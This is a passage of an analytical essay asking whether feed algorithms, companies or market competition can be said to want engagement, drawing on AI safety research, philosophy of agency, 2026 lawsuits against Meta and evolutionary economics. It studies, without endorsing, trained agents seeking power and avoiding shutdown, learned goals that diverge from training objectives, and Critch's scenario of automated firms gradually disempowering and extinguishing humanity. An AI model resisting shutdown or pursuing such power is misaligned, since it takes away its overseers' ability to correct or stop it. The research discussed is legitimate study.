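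"Most" here counts every rearrangement equally, but engineers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the requirement of optimality. It requires only that a decision procedure be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another.

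Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider every goal for which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and assume that the agent has learned one of these at random. Training does not constrain the values of states that the agent never visited. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or move to any of n states that it could keep returning to. For each goal that favours shutdown, there are n others that do not, each produced by swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of those states. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least n/(n+1) of the goals, or 90% if n is 9.

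This prediction is about trained models, but it assumes that they have goals, which the present view has to prove. Krakovna and Kramar list "the agent learns a goal during the training process" as one of their simplifying assumptions. They also assume that the agent gives enough weight to the distant future and that it cannot return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training.

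Turner now considers the original result's focus on optimal policies misleading and has said that the 2019 paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent optimises. On Turner's later reading, the theorems are informative about systems that already make plans to satisfy some internal utility function, but they do not show whether training produces such a system.

Even a system with goals may not pursue everything that would help it achieve them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many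 situations no option clearly offers more power than another, so the usefulness of power does not help us predict what an agent will do. The usefulness of power is more informative when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a ranker choosing between two posts is very far from having that chance.

### How a learned goal can differ from the objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search for anything. In the paper's terms, a system is an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser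 in this sense because it searches for good parameters, but the model it produces may or may not be one.

This definition differs from Dennett's approach because it depends on what happens inside the system, not on how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour. AlphaGo's policy network, which does not search ahead, may therefore count as an agent for Orseau and colleagues but not as an optimiser for Hubinger and colleagues. X's feed as a whole does fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it searches a few thousand posts for those with the highest weighted sum. But X's engineers wrote that formula themselves, and the search covers only which posts to show now, not what kind of person the user might become.

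If a trained model learns to optimise, its objective may differ from the one used in training. Training only favours objectives that lead to good results on the training data, and several may do so equally well. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but people care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated such a mismatch in the video game CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

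A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it wanted the coin.

Small changes to the training levels reduced the mismatch. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent still learned to find coins anywhere.

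The CoinRun results are better evidence that the agent was not pursuing the coin than that it had some other particular goal. Langosco and colleagues considered whether it was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, and their further tests favoured moving right. But its behaviour also fits a fairly short rule that does not mention a goal, "keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way". Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires the comparison between agents and devices that Orseau and colleagues developed, though they made that comparison explicitly only in a simpler grid world.

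The reward also did not determine which substitute the agent would learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, but no one could have predicted from the reward alone that colour would matter more than shape.

Thorstad objects that many of these examples depend on very simple systems, and that a model trained on a huge range of text is much less likely to make such mistakes. Variety in training does help, but the CoinRun levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin, which was the one thing that had to vary. Similarly, a feed's training data may cover millions of people and still never separate "posts that get clicks" from "posts of the kind that have got clicks so far".

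### Whether models learn to want reward

A model might also learn to pursue the reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we should not expect this by default. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which are reinforcement learning algorithms that make actions more likely when they have led to reward. If someone presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If thoughts about the button played no part in the robot's behaviour, there is no reason for the reward to strengthen them.

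Turner argues that training selects for whatever always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward. This is a response to the natural objection that training selects for models that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce models that have reward as their goal. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the object and reaching red things.

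*When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions an objection by the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has also become less confident that his view holds for language models, which have already read about reward before reinforcement learning starts. If a model already has thoughts about reward, training can strengthen them. A model could therefore seek reward, but we can't infer that it does just because engineers used reward to train it.

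Turner suggests calling a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. To test OneRec, we could look for videos that the reward model overrates but people skip. If OneRec recommends them, it may only be because similar videos earned a reward in training. We would have better evidence of reward-seeking if OneRec started recommending an unfamiliar kind of video as soon as it had information that the reward model would overrate it.

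### Separating a goal from what usually goes with it

Nobody could tell whether the agent was heading for the coin or the end of the level until the two were in different places. Anyone who says that a trained model has a goal needs to separate the possible goals in a similar way. Russell's argument requires separating clicks today from changes in the user that bring clicks later.

Consider the moderate user again. The table gives what three possible models would do if one-sided posts had different effects:

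| Effect of one-sided posts | A model that seeks clicks today | A model that changes users to get more clicks over a year | A model with a fixed habit of showing one-sided posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More clicks today, whether or not the user changes | Shows them | Shows them | Shows them |
| Fewer clicks today, but the user becomes a partisan | Does not show them | Shows them | Shows them |
| Fewer clicks today, and the user stays moderate | Does not show them | Does not show them | Shows them |

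The first row is the easiest to observe on a real platform, but it does not distinguish the models. Russell's claim predicts a difference between the second and third rows. Researchers have looked for such effects by training recommenders on simulated users, whose preferences they can control.

To test the argument that systems seek power as a means, we need to check whether they seek it for the sake of another goal. Suppose an agent resists shutdown while it still has work to do. A desire to finish the task would explain this as well as a desire to survive. We could let another program finish the task after the shutdown, and make sure the agent has this information. If it stops resisting, staying on was only a means to finishing the task. If it keeps resisting, it may value staying on for some other reason, or it may just have learned a habit of resisting. Tests of language-model agents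 also need to distinguish these possibilities.

As in the adaptation test, retraining the model between the two conditions could produce the change without the model having the goal. To credit the model with the goal, we would want a frozen copy to treat the two kinds of user differently based on information in its input. That information would also have to be new to the model, because if training had already paired a certain sign with one-sided posts, we would expect the same behaviour from a habit.

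## The view that the goal belongs to the company

Even if no trained model has a goal, people at the company may still want engagement. They choose the scoring formula and the launch metric, change them when they dislike the results, and profit from the advertising. On this view, "the algorithm wants engagement" should read "the company wants engagement", much as "the alarm clock wants me up at seven" is about whoever set the alarm.

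Some critics treat this as a rule for writing about technology. In the essay *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022), Emily Tucker announced that the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law would stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Its staff would instead name the companies behind a product and attribute agency to the people who build and use it, "never to the technology itself". Such critics worry about what the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) call *agency laundering*, in which someone obscures their own responsibility for a result by handing the task to an automated system and then pointing to the system.

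These arguments are about who is responsible. The people who build recommenders have given some evidence on a separate question, which is whether the company's goals also predict what its feed will do.

### Recommenders as traps

In *Captivating algorithms* (2018), the anthropologist Nick Seaver describes fieldwork with American developers of music recommenders between 2011 and 2016. One of them, whom Seaver calls Mike, was chief scientist of a personalised radio service. The service tailored its playlists closely to its regular listeners but had no data on new ones, so it played them hits. "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked," Mike explained. He also boasted that the company measured how every change affected listening and retention.

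Developers had not always talked like this. In the 1990s they built recommenders to help people find things in large catalogues, and they came to judge these systems by how accurately they predicted users' ratings. The standard measure was the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If a system predicts 4 stars and 3 stars and the user gives 5 and 3, the error is √((1 + 0) / 2), or about 0.71. In 2009 Netflix paid a million dollars to a team that had reduced its error by 10%, but it never used the winning algorithm. It was unwieldy, and Netflix was changing from a DVD rental company into a streaming service that needed to keep its subscribers watching.

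Across the industry, companies replaced prediction error with what Seaver calls "captivation metrics", such as the number of daily users and the length of their sessions. Researchers had scientific reasons for the change too, since beyond a certain point more accurate predictions did not make users more satisfied. But the new business model helps explain why companies settled on retention, a choice no one would have predicted from the old algorithms.

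Seaver compares recommenders to animal traps. The ethnologist Otis Mason wrote in 1900 that a trap works as though the hunter's thought were locked up in its parts. Someone who knows what the hunter wants and how foxes behave can predict a lot about a fox trap. But if the foxes start using another path, the trap stays where it is until the hunter moves it. The trap therefore passes the adaptation test only together with the hunter, just as the thermostat passes only together with its designers.

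The comparison also suggests a limit to the company view. A trap the hunter has forgotten still catches animals, and a ranker can go on promoting angry posts after everyone at the company regrets it. Until someone changes the ranker, its formula predicts the feed better than the company's current wishes do. Seaver doesn't think the hunter's will explains everything either, because whether a trap works also depends on what the animal does.

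### When a company counts as an agent

A sceptic might reply that "the company wants" is just as loose as "the algorithm wants". Mike began as the only person working on his company's algorithm, but by the time Seaver met him he was running "teams of teams". It is not obvious that so many people have a goal as a group.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. For example, a driver who sees someone walking straight towards a crosswalk does better to infer that the person wants to cross than to work out where each leg movement will lead. Businesses, universities and governments qualify as agents under this definition, but so do many AI systems. We therefore cannot use it to decide whether the company or the algorithm has the goal.

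In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set more demanding conditions. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act to bring how things are into line with how they should be. A company's dashboards and research reports can represent how things are, and its targets can specify how things should be. The company must also be reasonably consistent, which a group can easily fail to be even when each of its members is.

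Suppose three managers decide by majority vote whether to launch a change that pushes harmful posts down the feed. They agree to launch it if and only if it reduces harm and the drop in app opens is acceptable.

| | Does it reduce harm? | Is the loss acceptable? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
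| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. A company that voted on all three questions would hold contradictory views, and nobody could predict its next decision from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, count all members equally, settle every question by the same rule using only the opinions on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

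A group that wants to act as a single agent therefore has to give up one of these requirements. For example, the managers could vote only on the two conditions and derive the decision from the results. The company would then launch the change even though two of its three managers oppose it. This is why List and Pettit think we cannot determine a group's attitude on each issue just from its members' attitudes on that issue.

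A company can also keep its decisions consistent by adopting a launch rule. Suppose it keeps any change that raises app opens by at least 0.1%, provided that reports of harmful posts do not rise. Its staff no longer need to vote, and its decisions stay consistent even when they resign. If angry posts stopped bringing people back, the company would start keeping different changes under the same rule. "The company wants app opens" would therefore still predict its decisions well after changes of staff, models and tactics, whereas a list of what each employee wants would soon be out of date.

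List and Pettit also argue that a group can be responsible for what it does. To be responsible, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and evaluate the options, and control which one it takes. A company whose researchers report harm to managers who can act on it seems to meet these conditions, though it might deny having control and blame its competitors. A ranker that only predicts likes and replies does not meet the second condition, because it cannot evaluate whether it should promote a post.

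### Effects nobody chose

Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer called Mark, who builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network. The recommender also makes users more polarised. In one version, Mark is dismayed when he finds this out, while in another he carries on regardless. The software and its effects are the same in both.

They classify the first version as a failure of "direct alignment", because the system does not serve its operator's goals as a whole. Mark gave it too narrow an objective. The second is a failure of "social alignment", because the system does what Mark wants at other people's expense.

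Mark does not have polarisation as a goal in either version. Suppose his engineers offer him two changes that would each halve polarisation. The first would not affect engagement, and the second would reduce it by 1%. If Mark wanted polarisation, he would reject both. If he only wants engagement, he will reject the second but has no reason to reject the first. If polarisation dismays him, he will accept the first and perhaps the second. So a critic who has only seen a company reject changes that reduce engagement has evidence that it wants engagement, but not that it wants its users to be polarised.

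None of these simple descriptions of a company fits Facebook's decision to weaken its "bad for the world" model for the sake of app opens, rather than drop it. A company would act this way if it cared about the problem but would give up only so many app opens to reduce it.

However, people often say that someone caused a harm intentionally even when he was indifferent to it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. Of the people given this story, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Many people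 would presumably say that the second Mark polarised his users on purpose. That may be a fair judgement of Mark, but it is a poor guide to what he will do next, because he would happily take the free change.

An effect that nobody ordered is also not necessarily an accident. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report dice rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could instead tell a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy. None of them had to tell the machine to lie. Similarly, an executive who sets a target for the time users spend on a product can get a more compulsive product without asking for one.

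### Teams with rival metrics

Large companies rarely have just one metric. A company may judge its growth team by app opens, its advertising team by revenue and its safety team by reports of harm. Korinek and Balwit mention Condorcet's old result that majority voting can produce circular preferences. Suppose the growth team ranks three feeds A, B, C from best to worst, the advertising team ranks them B, C, A, and the safety team ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three teams prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

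If this company replaces its feed whenever two teams prefer another one, it will keep cycling through the same feeds. No single corporate goal would reliably predict the next change, but ascribing a goal to each team would predict every one. Whether the goal belongs to the company therefore depends on how it handles conflicts between metrics. If it always puts app opens first, its goal is app opens, even if its mission statement emphasises safety, but if the choice depends on who was in the meeting, the goals belong to the teams.

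Teams can also use the same metric for different purposes. The developers whom Seaver met often wanted to help users, while the business side wanted to capture them. Retention suited both, because the developers took continued listening as a sign of satisfaction. Mike could sincerely say that he was working in his listeners' interest and also trying to get them addicted. A company can therefore pursue retention single-mindedly even if many of its employees would describe their own aims differently.

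### Whether goal-talk shifts blame

Critics of attributing goals to algorithms often assume that doing so makes people seem less responsible. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* Participants read a story about AI-generated art that described the AI as either a tool or an agent. When it was described as an agent, they assigned less responsibility to the artist who used it but more to the technologist who developed it.

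Some of the blame moved from one person to another. This makes the result hard to apply to social media, where the same company usually develops the algorithm and uses it. The wording might make readers think less about the managers who deployed a feed and more about the engineers who built it, with no clear effect on how much they blame the company.

In eight studies reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023), people read about hiring decisions that discriminated by gender. They were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible. They reacted this way because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced.

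This is almost the opposite of what the critics fear. The company benefited because people did not attribute a human motive to the software. A sentence like "the algorithm wants you to be angry" attributes such a motive, so it might cause more outrage, though perhaps at the wrong target. Joo (2024) found in three studies that people blame an AI more for a moral transgression when they see it as having a mind.

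Wording may also matter less than critics expect. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some in human terms and some in plainer ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. The study measured trust rather than blame, but its result is a reason not to assume that a verb such as "wants" has a large effect by itself. The better-supported worry is that companies escape some blame when an algorithm makes the decision, however people describe the algorithm.

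### Whose choices a feed expresses

American courts have had to decide whose choices a feed expresses, because the First Amendment protects a company's own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms moderate content. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order. On this account, a feed such as Facebook's can express the company's views, much as a newspaper's opinion page expresses the views of its editors.

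Kagan left open the case of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without any independent standards for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a concurring opinion, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company's owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines what counts as hateful. Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar doubt about algorithms whose decisions even their programmers cannot explain.

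X's formula falls between these cases. It depends on how users are likely to behave, but engineers chose the weights, including a large negative one for reports. A model that generated the whole feed without separate weights would be closer to Barrett's example. Whether the company has a goal is a slightly different question from the one the judges considered, since a company can want engagement without having any opinion about the posts that produce it.

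A company that claims a feed as its own expression may also face liability for it. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting it. A federal appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect the company from claims about them.

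### The trials of 2026

The lawsuits over addictive design target the company directly. New Mexico, for example, based its case on Meta's own conduct "in designing and maintaining its products", according to a briefing by the state's Department of Justice.

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total (PPC Land, *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, 2026). Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal (WTOP, *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, 2026). In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the company had also created a public nuisance. He found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep users on its platforms longer, and that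 these features had contributed to higher rates of depression (Volack and Zahn, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). Meta must pay $567 million for treatment and prevention.

According to the ruling, Meta intended to keep people on its platforms, and the depression was an unintended consequence. Biedscheid compared the platforms' harmful effects to "emissions" that put the surrounding community at risk, as quoted in IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*. A factory's owners do not want smoke, but they may still have to pay for it. Proponents of the company view can therefore accept that nobody chose the harm and still hold the company responsible for it.

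However, Biedscheid did not order Meta to change its ranking. He repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not, KANW (2026) reported, although he had rejected Section 230 as a defence against the nuisance claim itself. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, by the blogger rawveg (2026), quotes the order as granting "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". If a feed is the company's own expression, it is easier to hold the company responsible for it but harder for a court to order changes to it.

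In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman's mental health by designing their services to be addictive, and awarded $6 million. The jurors did not find Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, credible (Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). A second trial in the city, against Meta and Snap, ended without a verdict after Meta settled during jury selection and Snap then settled too (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

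The largest case was in Oakland, where states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the harm. In August, Meta settled claims by 47 states for $17 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The federal judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Before the settlement, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's record on child safety.

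Internal documents matter in these cases because they show what the company knew. The states began their investigation after the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. In filings made public in November 2025, school districts that are also suing Meta described an internal study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. The districts accuse Meta of burying the result, and Meta says the study's method was flawed. If the districts are right, Meta resembles the Mark who finds out and carries on. Even then, the documents would show that Meta tolerated the harm, not that it aimed to cause it.

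We can test the company view by watching what Meta does under the settlement. Ortutay lists a hard daily cap on children's time on Facebook and Instagram, an end to push notifications during school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts. If the problem was only badly designed features, removing them should largely solve it. If Meta has the goal of holding teenagers' attention, we should expect its staff to look for other ways to do so within the new limits, such as getting more teenagers to use the full time allowed.

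## The view that competition supplies the goal

If Meta's staff look for ways around the settlement, it may be because Meta wants teenagers' attention, or because teenagers who left Instagram would go to TikTok. If the reason is competition, new managers would soon behave much like the old ones, since they would face the same rivals. On this view, the goal comes from selection pressure. Feeds that hold attention survive and spread, and others disappear, whatever anyone at the companies intends.

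Biologists often talk about goals that nobody chose. No one designed swallows, but it seems natural to say they fly south because they want to escape the cold.

### Organisms and the process that produced them

According to Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of talking about agents and goals in biology. Type 1 agential thinking treats something that natural selection has produced, usually an organism, as if it were an agent with a goal. Okasha considers this often justified. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as the agent, which he thinks often leads to confusion.

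For example, harmful traits can spread, although we would expect them to die out if "natural selection wants animals to have as many offspring as possible." Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes a fruit fly species in which some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that stops them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome, so they have far fewer viable sperm. Suppose a normal male fathers 100 offspring and passes his X chromosome to the 50 daughters. A male with the variant fathers only 70, but all of them are daughters and inherit it. The variant can therefore spread even though each male that carries it fathers 30 fewer offspring.

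We cannot explain this trait as something the fly wants, either. Okasha argues that type 1 thinking requires "unity of purpose", meaning that an organism's traits have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own fitness. Parasites can disrupt this unity too. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Biologists can explain most of what the ant does by how it helps the ant survive and reproduce, but they cannot explain the climb this way.

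Such conflicts are usually minor, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. That is why Okasha thinks treating organisms as agents captures a real pattern that we would miss if we only listed what each trait is for. But the pattern explains why a behaviour has persisted, not what goes on inside the animal. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists may say that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha points out that the bee does not really want anything and is only following its hormonal impulses.

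Okasha makes these arguments about organisms and does not extend them to trained models, companies or markets. The analogy between organisms and these other cases is loose in places. Companies, for instance, have no genes, and they can deliberately copy a rival, as Instagram did with TikTok's algorithmic feed.

With that caution, "feeds that have survived competition act as if they wanted people to come back" is a type 1 claim. It can be true even if every ranker only predicts likes and replies, just as the bee can have no wishes about the queen's offspring. It would be false if successful feeds were full of features that drove people away without benefiting the company in some other way.

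"The market wants engagement" is a type 2 claim, and it can mislead us in the same way as the claim about natural selection. Suppose a company rewards its notification team for clicks in the first two weeks. Other teams copy whichever team gets the most clicks, so notifications multiply. Yet Facebook found that sending more notifications lowered engagement over a year. The practice spreads inside the company while harming it, as the variant of the X chromosome does in its population.

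Spam is more like the fluke. If spammers learn which posts get replies, a ranker that weights replies will promote their posts, which benefits the spammers and may harm the company. Someone who inferred the company's goal from its feed would wrongly conclude that the company wanted to promote spam.

### Whether purpose has to be unified

Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. Some flowering plants produce no pollen because of mitochondrial genes that benefit from this. Okasha would say that male sterility is a goal of those genes and not of the plant. Wilson asks why we should not say instead that the plant has decided on the whole to tolerate it. People have conflicting aims too, and we stop crediting them with goals only in extreme cases. If partial unity is enough, it is hard to say when a biologist has to stop treating the organism as the agent and treat its genes as agents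 instead.

The objection applies even more to companies, since none is fully unified. "Tolerates" is also a good word for what Facebook did when it weakened its "bad for the world" model without dropping it. But if we say that a company wants whatever benefits it and tolerates whatever does not, nothing it does could count against the description. It becomes a prediction only if we specify in advance what the company will tolerate, such as a 1% drop in app opens but not a 2% drop.

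The biologist Andy Gardner thinks Okasha concentrates on the wrong question. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he argues that treating organisms as agents is justified by the testable predictions biologists get from it, not by how accurately it describes organisms. Scientists often use fictions. Some ecologists, for example, treat the size of a rabbit population as a complex number, with an imaginary part, because this helps them study its cycles. Biologists can likewise calculate what the best possible trait would be without believing that the actual trait is the best, but they have to specify who the agent is and what its goal is.

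By this standard, some disputes have no answer and do not need one. In a group of genetically identical individuals, whatever is best for the group is also best for each member. Treating the group as the agent therefore gives the same predictions as treating each member as one, and Gardner regards both as equally valid. Likewise, if a company could survive with only one kind of feed, "the company wants engagement" and "competition rewards engagement" would predict the same feed, and arguing about which is right would be pointless. The question matters when a company has some freedom to choose its feed, or when its circumstances change.

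### Profitable firms, whatever their owners want

Economists have faced a similar problem. Their textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit, but in 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs, not in the way this theory prescribes. Levallois (2008) notes in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* that some historians see a paper by Armen Alchian as one of the last contributions to the controversy that followed.

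In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argues that economists can make predictions without assuming anything about what firms are trying to do. Profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whether their owners were clever or lucky. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of the travellers knew. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, without any traveller changing route.

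Alchian's prediction is about the whole set of firms, and it can come true even if no single firm changes. This helps to distinguish selection from the pursuit of a goal. Suppose two apps have the same number of users, and angry posts make up 30% of the posts on one and 10% on the other. Now suppose angry posts stop bringing people back.

| | Angrier app | Calmer app | Angry posts in the average user's feed |
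|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% angry, half of all users | 10% angry, half of all users | 20% |
| If users move and neither app changes | 30% angry, a quarter of all users | 10% angry, three quarters of all users | 15% |
| If the angrier app changes its ranking | 20% angry, half of all users | 10% angry, half of all users | 15% |

A study that measured only what the average user sees would find the same drop in both cases. Selection alone can explain the drop in the first case, but in the second the angrier app has adapted, as we would expect from a company whose goal is to bring people back. Real markets usually combine the two, and Alchian's full theory also includes imitation and trial and error by firms.

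Alchian's argument is also weaker than the common claim that competition forces companies to maximise engagement. A firm can survive without making the largest possible profit, as long as it makes some profit and does well compared with its actual rivals. Facebook might have kept the stronger version of its "bad for the world" model and still made plenty of money. A manager who says competition left the company no choice needs evidence that the alternative would have led to losses, or at least to a decline the company could not have stopped.

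Also, the market in Alchian's theory selects for profit, which isn't the same as engagement. If angry posts kept users on an app but scared off its advertisers, competition would work against those posts.

We can learn little about why an app succeeded from its long survival alone. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the two players are tied again. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing, and someone who met only these might think the players in the lead were very skilled. To find out whether an engaging feed helped an app survive, we would also need to know how many apps with similar feeds had failed.

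### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applies a similar idea to a future economy run largely by AI systems. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch 2021) defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of the walkers, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, writes in a comment that the roles in such a process, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the particular agents who fill them.

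Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The automated companies trade more and more with each other until they no longer need anything from outside. Each one roughly maximises production in its own industry. Eventually, they use up or destroy things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out. In a second version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, some banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose influence. Humanity dies out in both of these versions too.

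The versions all involve competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop that keeps eliminating slower producers, including people. But he advises against treating such processes as agents, and so avoids the type 2 thinking that Okasha warns about.

The idea predicts that if a process is robust in this sense, closing or reforming one company will not prevent the outcome for long, because another will take over its role. Reducing the competitive pressure should work better. Critch would be wrong about an industry if one company's departure changed it permanently while competition stayed as intense.

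The production web is not evidence that any real process is robust, because Critch wrote all three endings. The restaurant is also an imperfect comparison. The walkers reach it because each wants to eat there, but nobody in the production web wants people to die out.

Critics commenting on the post pointed out another gap. A company whose owners cared about people would also automate, trade and produce as much as it could, and the owners could then spend the profits on clean water. Competition would explain why companies produce a great deal, but not why none of the benefit reaches people. For the story to end as it does, either the software must fail to do what the owners want, or caring for people must be so expensive that companies doing it lose to their competitors.

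### How fast competition works

One of the critics argued that caring for people would be cheap and that competition would punish it very slowly. Suppose almost everyone saves and reinvests 99% of their income, while one group saves only 95% and spends the rest on people's welfare. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, then when the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's wealth has grown by a factor of

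10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

The group has therefore kept about 69% of its original share of the economy. The critic estimated that its share would fall by about half, so the argument is stronger than the critic thought. The economy would have to grow about 28-million-fold for the share to halve. At 3% a year, even 10,000-fold growth takes more than three centuries.

The result depends on how much the group gives up:

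| Savings rate of the group, when others save 99% | Share it keeps after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 25% | 0.1% |

According to the critic, people around the world now save about 25% of their income. If most of the economy switched to saving 99% and one group did not, that group would almost vanish from the economy. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much it would cost to look after people in such an economy, which the critic expects to be a tiny fraction of income. Defenders of the production web reply that competition works through more than savings. People who care about other things may still invest in the most ruthless companies, or copy them, because that is the easiest way to keep up. Humans could then lose control gradually, without any single system seizing it, which later writers call gradual disempowerment.

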